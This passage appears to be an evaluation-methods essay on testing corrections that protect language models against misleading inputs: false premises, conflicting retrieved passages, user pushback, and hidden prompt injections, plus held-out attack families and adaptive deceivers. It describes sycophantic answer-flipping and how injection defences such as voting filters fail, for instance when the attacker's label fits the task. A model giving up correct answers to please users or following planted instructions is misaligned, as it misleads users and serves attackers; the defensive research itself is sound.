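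Chen and colleagues tested two corrections that change the model's activations. Direction steering takes the average difference between activations when the model corrects a claim and when it goes along with it, then adds that difference at a middle layer while the model writes. Payload amplification finds words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones, since these tend to be the false claim, and strengthens their influence near the end of the network.

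The table compares both against a plain instruction to check facts. The correction rate is measured on 134 requests that contain false claims. MMLU-Pro, the general multiple-choice test, is the check for side effects.

| Correction | Qwen3.5-9B, correction rate | Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B, correction rate | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
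| Instruction | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Direction steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Payload amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Steering produced the largest gain on Qwen and lowered its MMLU-Pro score by almost 17 points. But the 134 requests were selected because Qwen had failed on them, which is why its baseline is 0%. In a smaller comparison, steering in a random direction raised the rate to 10% and steering in the learned direction raised it to 50%, so the learned direction clearly matters, but some of the gain doesn't depend on knowledge of corrections. Llama's results are a fairer guide to the size of the effect because the requests weren't selected for its failures. Llama gained 14 points from steering and 10 from amplification.

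The MMLU-Pro figures need some caution. The sample has 233 questions, but none of Qwen's accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. The researchers may have weighted the subjects or excluded some answers. If they excluded unreadable ones, part of the change in accuracy could come from which answers remained. It is also unclear why amplifying a false claim would make a model nine points better at exam questions that contain no false claims.

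Even an exact MMLU-Pro score would be an incomplete test of harm. It can detect general damage to reasoning, but a multiple-choice exam contains no user claims for the model to dispute. The evaluation lacks a benign version of the literature-review request, with the launch date correctly given as 2012. Chen and colleagues report McNemar's tests for the correction rates, and the same tests would work for needless corrections of requests with correct dates.

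### Retrieved text that conflicts with what the model knows

When a model is given retrieved passages, a correction can favor either the passage or what the model learned in training. The passage may be wrong where the training data gave the right answer, or it may be right where the training data is out of date.

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, deals with outdated knowledge. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token with and without the passage, and the method exaggerates the difference:

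score = (1 + α) × log(probability with the passage) − α × log(probability without it)

This method has the same form as the contrastive decoding used for images. Researchers commonly test it on passages in which they have replaced the true answer with another one, and they count the replacement as correct. The test therefore measures whether the model follows the passage. These passages are misleading by the definition used here, so a higher score means that they mislead the model more often.

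The adjustment can also make correct answers wrong when the passage and the model agree. Suppose a passage says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, four years after construction began in 1933, and the question is what year it opened. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | α = 1 | α = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 (right) | 80% | 70% | 13% | 66% |
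| 1933 | 1% | 20% | 86% | 25% |
| Another year | 19% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

The model would have answered correctly with or without the passage. But the passage made 1933 twenty times as likely, and with α = 1 the method weights that increase so heavily that it selects 1933 instead.

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by setting α separately for each token, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common, so the correction weakens gradually as the sets become more alike. In the example, the divergence is about 0.09, and 1937 stays well ahead. The researchers tested the method on both conflicting and ordinary passages. They found that fixed adjustments lowered accuracy when there was no conflict and that the adaptive version avoided much of the loss.

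The divergence only measures how much the passage changes the model's probabilities. A false passage can change them as much as a true one, so AdaCAD will strengthen the influence of both. To protect the model against false passages, a correction needs evidence about which source is right.

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looks for such evidence by having the model write down what it already knows about the question. The model then compares these notes with the retrieved passages, groups the statements that agree, and answers from the group that seems most reliable. The researchers report that, of the retrieval methods they tested, only this one did at least as well as the model without retrieval when the passages were at their worst. The comparison matters because switching retrieval off is the obvious alternative when every passage is bad. The result doesn't show what happens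 when the model is confidently out of date and a single correct passage contradicts it.

A full test would cover all four combinations of a right or wrong passage and a right or wrong answer from the model's own memory. A correction that always favours the passage will help when only the passage is right and harm when only the model's own answer is right, while one that always favours memory will do the opposite. When both are right, any change to the answer is harmful.

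### User pushback

Models often change their answer when a user objects, and developers may try to prevent this by instructing the model to keep its answer. Whether that helps depends on how often the user is right.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of input with maths and medical questions. After a model answered, it was sent a rebuttal that argued for the right answer if the model had been wrong and for a wrong answer if it had been right. The model moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 43.52% of cases and gave up a right answer in 14.66%. The paper calls both changes sycophancy, "progressive" and "regressive", and adds them together in its headline rate of about 58%.

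A correction that prevented all of these changes would have cut the headline rate to zero, but it would have saved only about 15 right answers in every 100 cases and lost about 44. Both figures are shares of all cases, so they also depend on how often each model's first answer was right. Dividing the first figure by the share of first answers that were right, and the second by the share that were wrong, would show how often models change their answers in response to bad and good objections, respectively.

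SycEval measures models without a correction. The following invented example shows what could happen when a model is instructed to hold firm. The user objects to the model's first answer in 200 conversations. That answer is right in 100 of them and wrong in the other 100.

| | Baseline | Told to hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its right answer when the user is wrong | 70 | 90 |
| Accepts the right answer when the user is right | 60 | 20 |
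| Right at the end, out of 200 | 130 | 110 |

The instruction improved resistance to wrong objections by 20 points but reduced openness to right ones by 40. A test with only wrong objections would have shown only the improvement. The instruction would help on balance only if more than two thirds of objections were wrong. It also made the model slightly worse at telling good objections from bad ones, with d′ falling from about 0.8 to 0.4.

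As with self-correction, asking a model to reconsider can itself suggest that its first answer was wrong. A user's objection may also contain new information the model should respond to, such as a missed step in a calculation. Evaluators could separate these effects by comparing objections that only say the answer is wrong with objections that give a reason. A good correction would make the model change its answer less often when the objection gives no reason, but still let it change when the reason is sound.

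### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection differs from the other three problems because the hidden text gives the model a different task. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a defence that uses extra computation to keep the model on its original task. It first generates several responses to the same input, five by default, each with a randomly chosen system prompt that suggests a different way of reasoning. The aim is to get at least one response that the hidden instruction hasn't affected.

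The method then uses the user's task to choose among the responses. If the task has a fixed list of answers, SecInfer discards responses that aren't on the list and takes a majority vote over the rest. Suppose the task is to sort a news article into world, sports, business or science, and three of the five responses give a verdict on whether the text is spam. Ordinary voting would return the spam verdict, but SecInfer discards those three responses and votes over the other two. For open-ended tasks, the method groups similar responses, and a judge model picks the group that best fits the user's request.

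Liu and colleagues use three measures, which fit the two-sided test well:

- Utility without an attack is performance on the user's task with clean documents, so it corresponds to benign accuracy.
- Utility under attack is performance on the same task when the document contains a hidden instruction. This corresponds to accuracy on misleading inputs.
- The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wanted, so it is a rate of trap answers.

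A system that returned nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, but its utility under attack would reveal the failure.

The tests covered four models, six kinds of user task and seven existing kinds of attack, with 100 contaminated samples for each combination of user task and attacker's task. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero, while utility on clean documents stayed about the same as the undefended model's.

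That result is stronger than most of those on false premises, but the undefended model generates only one response, so the comparison doesn't use equal computation. Liu and colleagues also compare SecInfer with ordinary voting, which gives a fairer measure of how much SecInfer lowers scores on clean inputs.

They also compared it with simpler prompt defences. Some put markers around the document, repeat the user's instruction after it, or add an instruction to ignore any commands inside. Others reword the document or split its words into different tokens to disrupt the attack. Liu and colleagues found these defences only marginally effective, particularly against attacks optimised by a program. Rewording also poses a clear risk to clean inputs, because it changes every document. If the task is to quote a contract clause or copy a product code, even an accurate paraphrase can make the answer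 wrong. Defences that detect and delete hidden instructions change only flagged documents, but a false alarm may remove text the user needs.

The researchers acknowledge that SecInfer's filter can't separate responses to the attacker's task from responses to the user's when both tasks have the same possible answers. For example, if the hidden instruction is to label the news article "business", that label is on the list of possible answers, and it will win the vote whenever most responses follow the instruction.

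The clean documents are also limited because they come from standard tests, such as news classification and exam questions, which rarely contain anything that looks like a command. An email that asks a colleague to disregard an earlier message, or a manual full of steps to follow, would be a harder benign item. The NotInject sentences test detectors in this way, and a similar set of whole documents, each with a task, would do the same for defences like SecInfer.

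### What the four problems share and where they differ

In all four cases, as with charts, the correction makes the model give less weight to a cue that is usually reliable, so the most important benign items are those where the same cue is present and correct.

| Problem | Benign item that tests for harm | What the studies mostly used |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in a question | The same request with a true statement | Questions without the user's statement, general exams, or true-premise questions |
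| Conflicting passage | A correct passage that contradicts outdated knowledge, or one that agrees with the model | Passages with a replaced answer, and ordinary passages |
| User pushback | A justified objection to a wrong answer | Justified objections, but without a correction |
| Hidden instruction | A document with harmless instructions in it | Ordinary documents |

The problems differ most in whether the model has to judge if a claim is true. It should accept a premise, a passage or an objection only if it is true, and a model that can't tell can accept fewer false claims only by rejecting more true ones. Wagner's premise-checking prompt is the clearest case. By contrast, a model should usually ignore a command hidden in a document, whether or not anything the command says is true. A defence can therefore rely on where the command came from or whether the response fits the user's task,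 without checking any facts. This may be why SecInfer nearly eliminated successful attacks with little apparent harm on clean documents, and why it fails when the attacker's answer also fits the task.

The harm on benign inputs also takes different forms. A model that needlessly objects to a true premise may still give a good answer, and the user can ignore the objection. If a model rejects a user's justified objection, the user is left with a wrong answer they had already noticed. Contrastive decoding can replace a correct date with a wrong one, and the user gets no sign of the change.

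## Checking that the result holds for new deceptions and new models

A correction can pass both tests and still fail after release. Users may meet kinds of deception that the tests left out, and people who want to mislead the system may adapt to the correction. The developer may also replace the model, and the correction can harm the new model even if it helped the old one.

### Holding out whole kinds of deception

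If a developer writes a warning using charts with inverted axes and then tests it on new charts of the same kind, the result doesn't show whether the warning works on other kinds of distortion. To test that, the evaluator has to withhold at least one whole kind from everyone who writes prompts, sets thresholds or trains a gate. With VisDeception's eight kinds, a developer could work on six and leave two for testing. For a gate that learns from examples, the evaluator can train eight versions, each without one kind, and test each version on the kind left out of its training.

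The benign twins of the held-out kinds of deception should stay out of tuning too. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) did the equivalent for detectors of attacks on AI agents. When it held out a family of attacks, it also held out benign sessions from the same machines, so a detector couldn't score well by recognising the machine. The paper treats the result on held-out attacks as the one relevant to deployment, and the result from ordinary splits, where every kind of attack appears in both training and test data, as an upper bound.

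In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) used held-out kinds of attack to compare three defences for Laya, an open model that reads a text, such as a support ticket, and chooses among named options by giving each a probability. Someone who controls part of the text may try to push Laya towards a wrong option. The researchers applied 81 alterations to each of 566 synthetic items. Eighteen of the alterations belonged to four "build" families, which the defences could draw on, and 49 belonged to nine held-out families. The other 14 were controls for finding out what makes an attack work.

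One defence is a sanitiser, which removes suspicious characters and sentences before the model reads the text. Khan and Akhil P wrote it using only the build families and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before they had any held-out results. Another defence fine-tunes the model on attacked examples. This changes the weights, so it isn't an inference-time correction, but it is a useful comparison. The last defence changes neither the text nor the weights and uses warning signs to decide whether to withhold the answer.

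The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a fine-tuned version of Laya, as a percentage of the items it answered correctly without an attack. The last column is for a second sanitiser, which the researchers wrote with all the families in mind.

| Kind of attack | No sanitiser | Sanitiser from build families | Sanitiser from all families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text (build) | 22.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
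| Inserted text, new wording (held out) | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| Altered characters (held out) | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| Altered or extra options (held out) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Padding (held out) | 21.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 |

The first sanitiser cut successful attacks by 72% on the inserted text it was designed for, but by only 27% on new wording. The second did much better on new wording and almost eliminated the harm from altered characters. If the developer sees the held-out kinds of attack, the evaluator would therefore report far more protection than users will get against unanticipated ones.

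Fine-tuning on the build families gave a different pattern. It cut attack success from 33.4% to 3.4% on new wording, but only from 25.4% to 20.2% on altered characters and new padding. Fine-tuning on a single family of inserted sentences cut success on new wording by the same 30 points, so new wording was hardly a new kind of attack for this defence. A held-out kind is a demanding test only if it misleads the model in a different way. A correction built on truncated axes, for example, would need testing on something like a 3D pie chart rather than a slightly different truncated axis.

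On unaltered items, the first sanitiser neither fixed nor broke any answers, though by Tango's method a loss of about 0.7 points is still possible. These items may also be too easy a test of harm, because the sanitiser deletes sentences containing certain phrases, which may be rare in ordinary texts.

The same two people wrote both the build families and the held-out families, and they acknowledge that another author's attacks would give different numbers. It's better to have someone outside the project write the held-out items.

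### Reporting each kind separately

An average over held-out kinds of input can hide complete failures. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network-attack detectors on six families of attack, leaving each family out of training in turn. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, the detectors' average catch rates on unseen attacks ranged from 22.8% to 76.2%. One detector caught 88.2% of the traffic from an unseen botnet after one training run and none of it after four others, so an evaluator who trained it only once could have reported either result.

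The same tests included two detectors trained only on benign traffic. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of unseen attacks, even though their areas under the curve were 0.88 and 0.90. The area averages over every threshold, but a gate uses only one, so the evaluator should report results at that threshold.

Some detectors do work on new kinds of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out four families of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and its own detector caught at least 99.9% of each with no false alarms. However, its benign test prompts came from the same collection as its benign training prompts, so this is only weak evidence that the detector would avoid false alarms on unfamiliar benign inputs.

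For charts, separate results for each kind of distortion matter because table extraction ranged from useless to fairly reliable depending on the kind. But each kind then needs enough items for its own test.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

The warning signs in Khan and Akhil P's study show how a threshold can shift. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of unaltered items from four familiar sets. They applied these thresholds to 220 unaltered items, some in other languages and some with a list of options new to the model. The table shows results for the fine-tuned Laya on four of the six signs. The area under the curve measures how well each sign separates successful attacks from the same items without an attack.

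| Warning sign | Area, held-out text and option attacks | Area, held-out characters and padding | False alarms on unfamiliar data | Accuracy after withholding a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.69 | 0.84 | 15% | 73.4% |
| Answer changes when the options are reversed | 0.74 | 0.83 | 18% | 73.1% |
| Answer shifts when option names are deleted from the text | 0.95 | 0.46 | 8% | 79.5% |
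| Answer shifts when one sentence is deleted | 0.71 | 0.66 | 14% | 67.9% |

False alarms rose from the intended 5% to between 8% and 18%. With 220 items, 8% is barely distinguishable from 5%, but the other three increases are too large to be chance. For the original Laya, the paper reports a range of 4% to 15%, although the highest rate among the four signs it lists individually is only 8%. The gating formula multiplies the benign loss by the false-alarm rate, so a gate with 18% false alarms does 3.6 times as much harm as one with the intended 5%.

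If a detector raises too many false alarms on a new source, a developer can reset its threshold using benign inputs alone, because the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on misleading ones. About 400 benign inputs from that source are enough to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 2 percentage points. Raising the threshold also means detecting fewer misleading inputs, so the evaluator has to measure the detection rate again.

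The last column comes from a mixed stream of unaltered items and held-out attacks, of which the model answered 67.7% correctly. For each sign, the researchers withheld the answers to the 20% of inputs that scored most suspicious on that sign. Using the sign based on option names, they withheld about 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones per 100 inputs. Using the sign based on deleting a sentence, they withheld about 7 wrong answers and 13 right ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

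Neither result would carry over to ordinary use, where far fewer inputs are attacks and most of the withheld inputs would be benign.

### Deceivers who respond to the correction

Someone who profits from misleading a new chart-reading tool may study how it works and look for inputs that still mislead it. A fixed test set contains only deceptions written before such people could respond to the tool, so results on it overstate the protection against them. This concern doesn't apply to a designer who carelessly inverts an axis, because that designer won't react to the tool.

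Even for a fixed set of attacks, the average success rate can be misleading. In Khan and Akhil P's study, the average held-out attack succeeded on 18% of items with the first sanitiser and 23% without it. But at least one of 34 attacks succeeded on 84% of items with the sanitiser and 87% without it. The sanitiser therefore gives little protection against a deceiver who can find the attack that works on each item.

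Something similar happened in image classification with defences that act at inference. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated nine defences that adjust either the image or the model for each input. In tests suited to each defence, all nine were less accurate under attack than their original papers had reported, and four had less than half the reported accuracy.

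Five of the nine defences were added to models that were already robust. One made no difference, and the other four lowered accuracy under attack by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The remaining four defences helped, but only on models with almost no robustness of their own. The best of them raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, while the five robust models reached 49.3% to 66.6% with no added defence. The nine defences made inference 2 to 518 times slower, and Croce and colleagues recommend weighing any gain against the extra computation.

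If deceivers have a reason to adapt to the correction, an independent team that knows how it works should test the complete system and put the same effort into testing the baseline. Without such a test, a developer can claim a gain only on the fixed test set.

### When the model changes

Table-based answering helped the weaker chart models but harmed GPT5-mini, because a less capable model answered from the table. A correction's weakest component can limit its performance, and a better main model may already perform above that limit. The evaluator can check for this with little effort by giving the answering component perfect tables made from the source data. If it still scores below the new model's baseline, better table extraction is unlikely to make the correction help.

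Instructions can also make little difference to stronger models. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, extra safety instructions changed the scores of three strong models by only +0.4, +0.3 and −0.3, while weaker models' scores changed more. A separate guardrail improved all six models' scores.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports that a strict prompt helped GPT-4o but hurt GPT-5 on school maths problems. The prompt told the model to use only the information in the problem and no common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with it, compared with 93 when the prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 solved 94.00% of 1,317 problems with the strict prompt and 96.36% with the simple one. The evidence that the strict prompt hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that it helped GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, it fixed four answers and broke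 none, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125. On GPT-5, the net loss of 31 answers gives an asymptotic p-value of at most 0.006, regardless of how many answers were fixed and how many were broken.

The opposite can happen too. In *Diagnosis Is Not a Policy*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models longer extracts from company reports to help them answer financial questions. The inputs weren't misleading, but adding retrieved text is a common correction.

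| Model | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | 1,147 | 33 | 47 | −1.2 points |
| Qwen 14B | 1,147 | 49 | 115 | −5.8 points |
| Qwen 27B | 1,147 | 57 | 36 | +1.8 points |
| Gemma 4B | 300 | 0 | 8 | −2.7 points |
| Gemma 12B | 300 | 11 | 8 | +1.0 point |
| Gemma 27B | 300 | 52 | 9 | +14.3 points |

Here the largest models gained and some smaller ones lost, perhaps because larger models are better at using new evidence to correct their errors. On a separate set of 300 questions, when the longer extract supplied all the missing evidence, Qwen 27B corrected 69% of its earlier errors, Qwen 14B 32% and Qwen 8B 12%. Size may not be the only reason for this difference, because the Qwen models come from different generations.

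You can't predict a correction's effect on a new model just by adjusting an old model's results for the new model's accuracy. Qwen 14B had a fix rate of 5.8% and a break rate of 38.3%. At those rates, Qwen 27B's accuracy would have fallen 21 points from its baseline of 60.7%, but it rose by 1.8 points.

### When to retest

After any change to the model, the prompt, the decoding settings or a component, the evaluator should rerun the baseline and the corrected system on both the misleading and the benign items. The correction should stay only if it passes both tests again, with the same margin on benign items. Some of the items should be new, because a new model may have seen published ones in training.

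Checking a new threshold for a gate takes less computation. The gate only chooses between the baseline's answer and the corrected one, so an evaluator who has stored both answers and the detector's score for every item can test the threshold without new model calls.

A model update, like a correction, can turn correct answers into wrong ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these changes negative flips and, as its title indicates, found no universal signal for predicting them. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the items after an update and count the negative flips.

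A company that rents a model may not hear about every update, so it can rerun the baseline on the same 300 items each week and count how many results have changed between right and wrong. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% of results changed between identical runs. At that rate, about four of the 300 would change by chance, and ten or more would change in fewer than 1% of weeks, so ten changes would be a good reason to repeat the full test. The company should measure its own rate first, since other models and settings may vary more.

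### What to report

Item-level results let other people repeat the paired tests, weigh help and harm differently, and look for harm to particular kinds of input. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing them should become a norm, partly because they show which test items are still informative. The files are small. Singh estimates that results for a test with a few thousand items take up a few megabytes, and all of Khan and Akhil P's result files total 40 megabytes.

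A report on a correction should contain:

- the exact prompts, code, model versions, decoding settings and thresholds, and the data used to choose them
- both sets of items with their answer keys, sources and kinds of deception, and a record of which items are twins or share a chart or passage
- the kinds of deception that the developers saw while building the correction, and the kinds they didn't
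- for every item in both sets, the raw answer and score from each run of the baseline, the correction and any placebo, with refusals and unreadable answers marked, and the detector's score if there is a gate
- the four accuracies, F and B for each set, and intervals for both changes, overall and for each kind of input
- the benign margin, the predictions and the planned tests, with dates, and any later changes to them
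- the break-even prevalence with its interval, and the extra calls, tokens and delay per question
- whether anyone tested the system against deceivers who respond to the correction
- the date of the test and the changes that would require a new one
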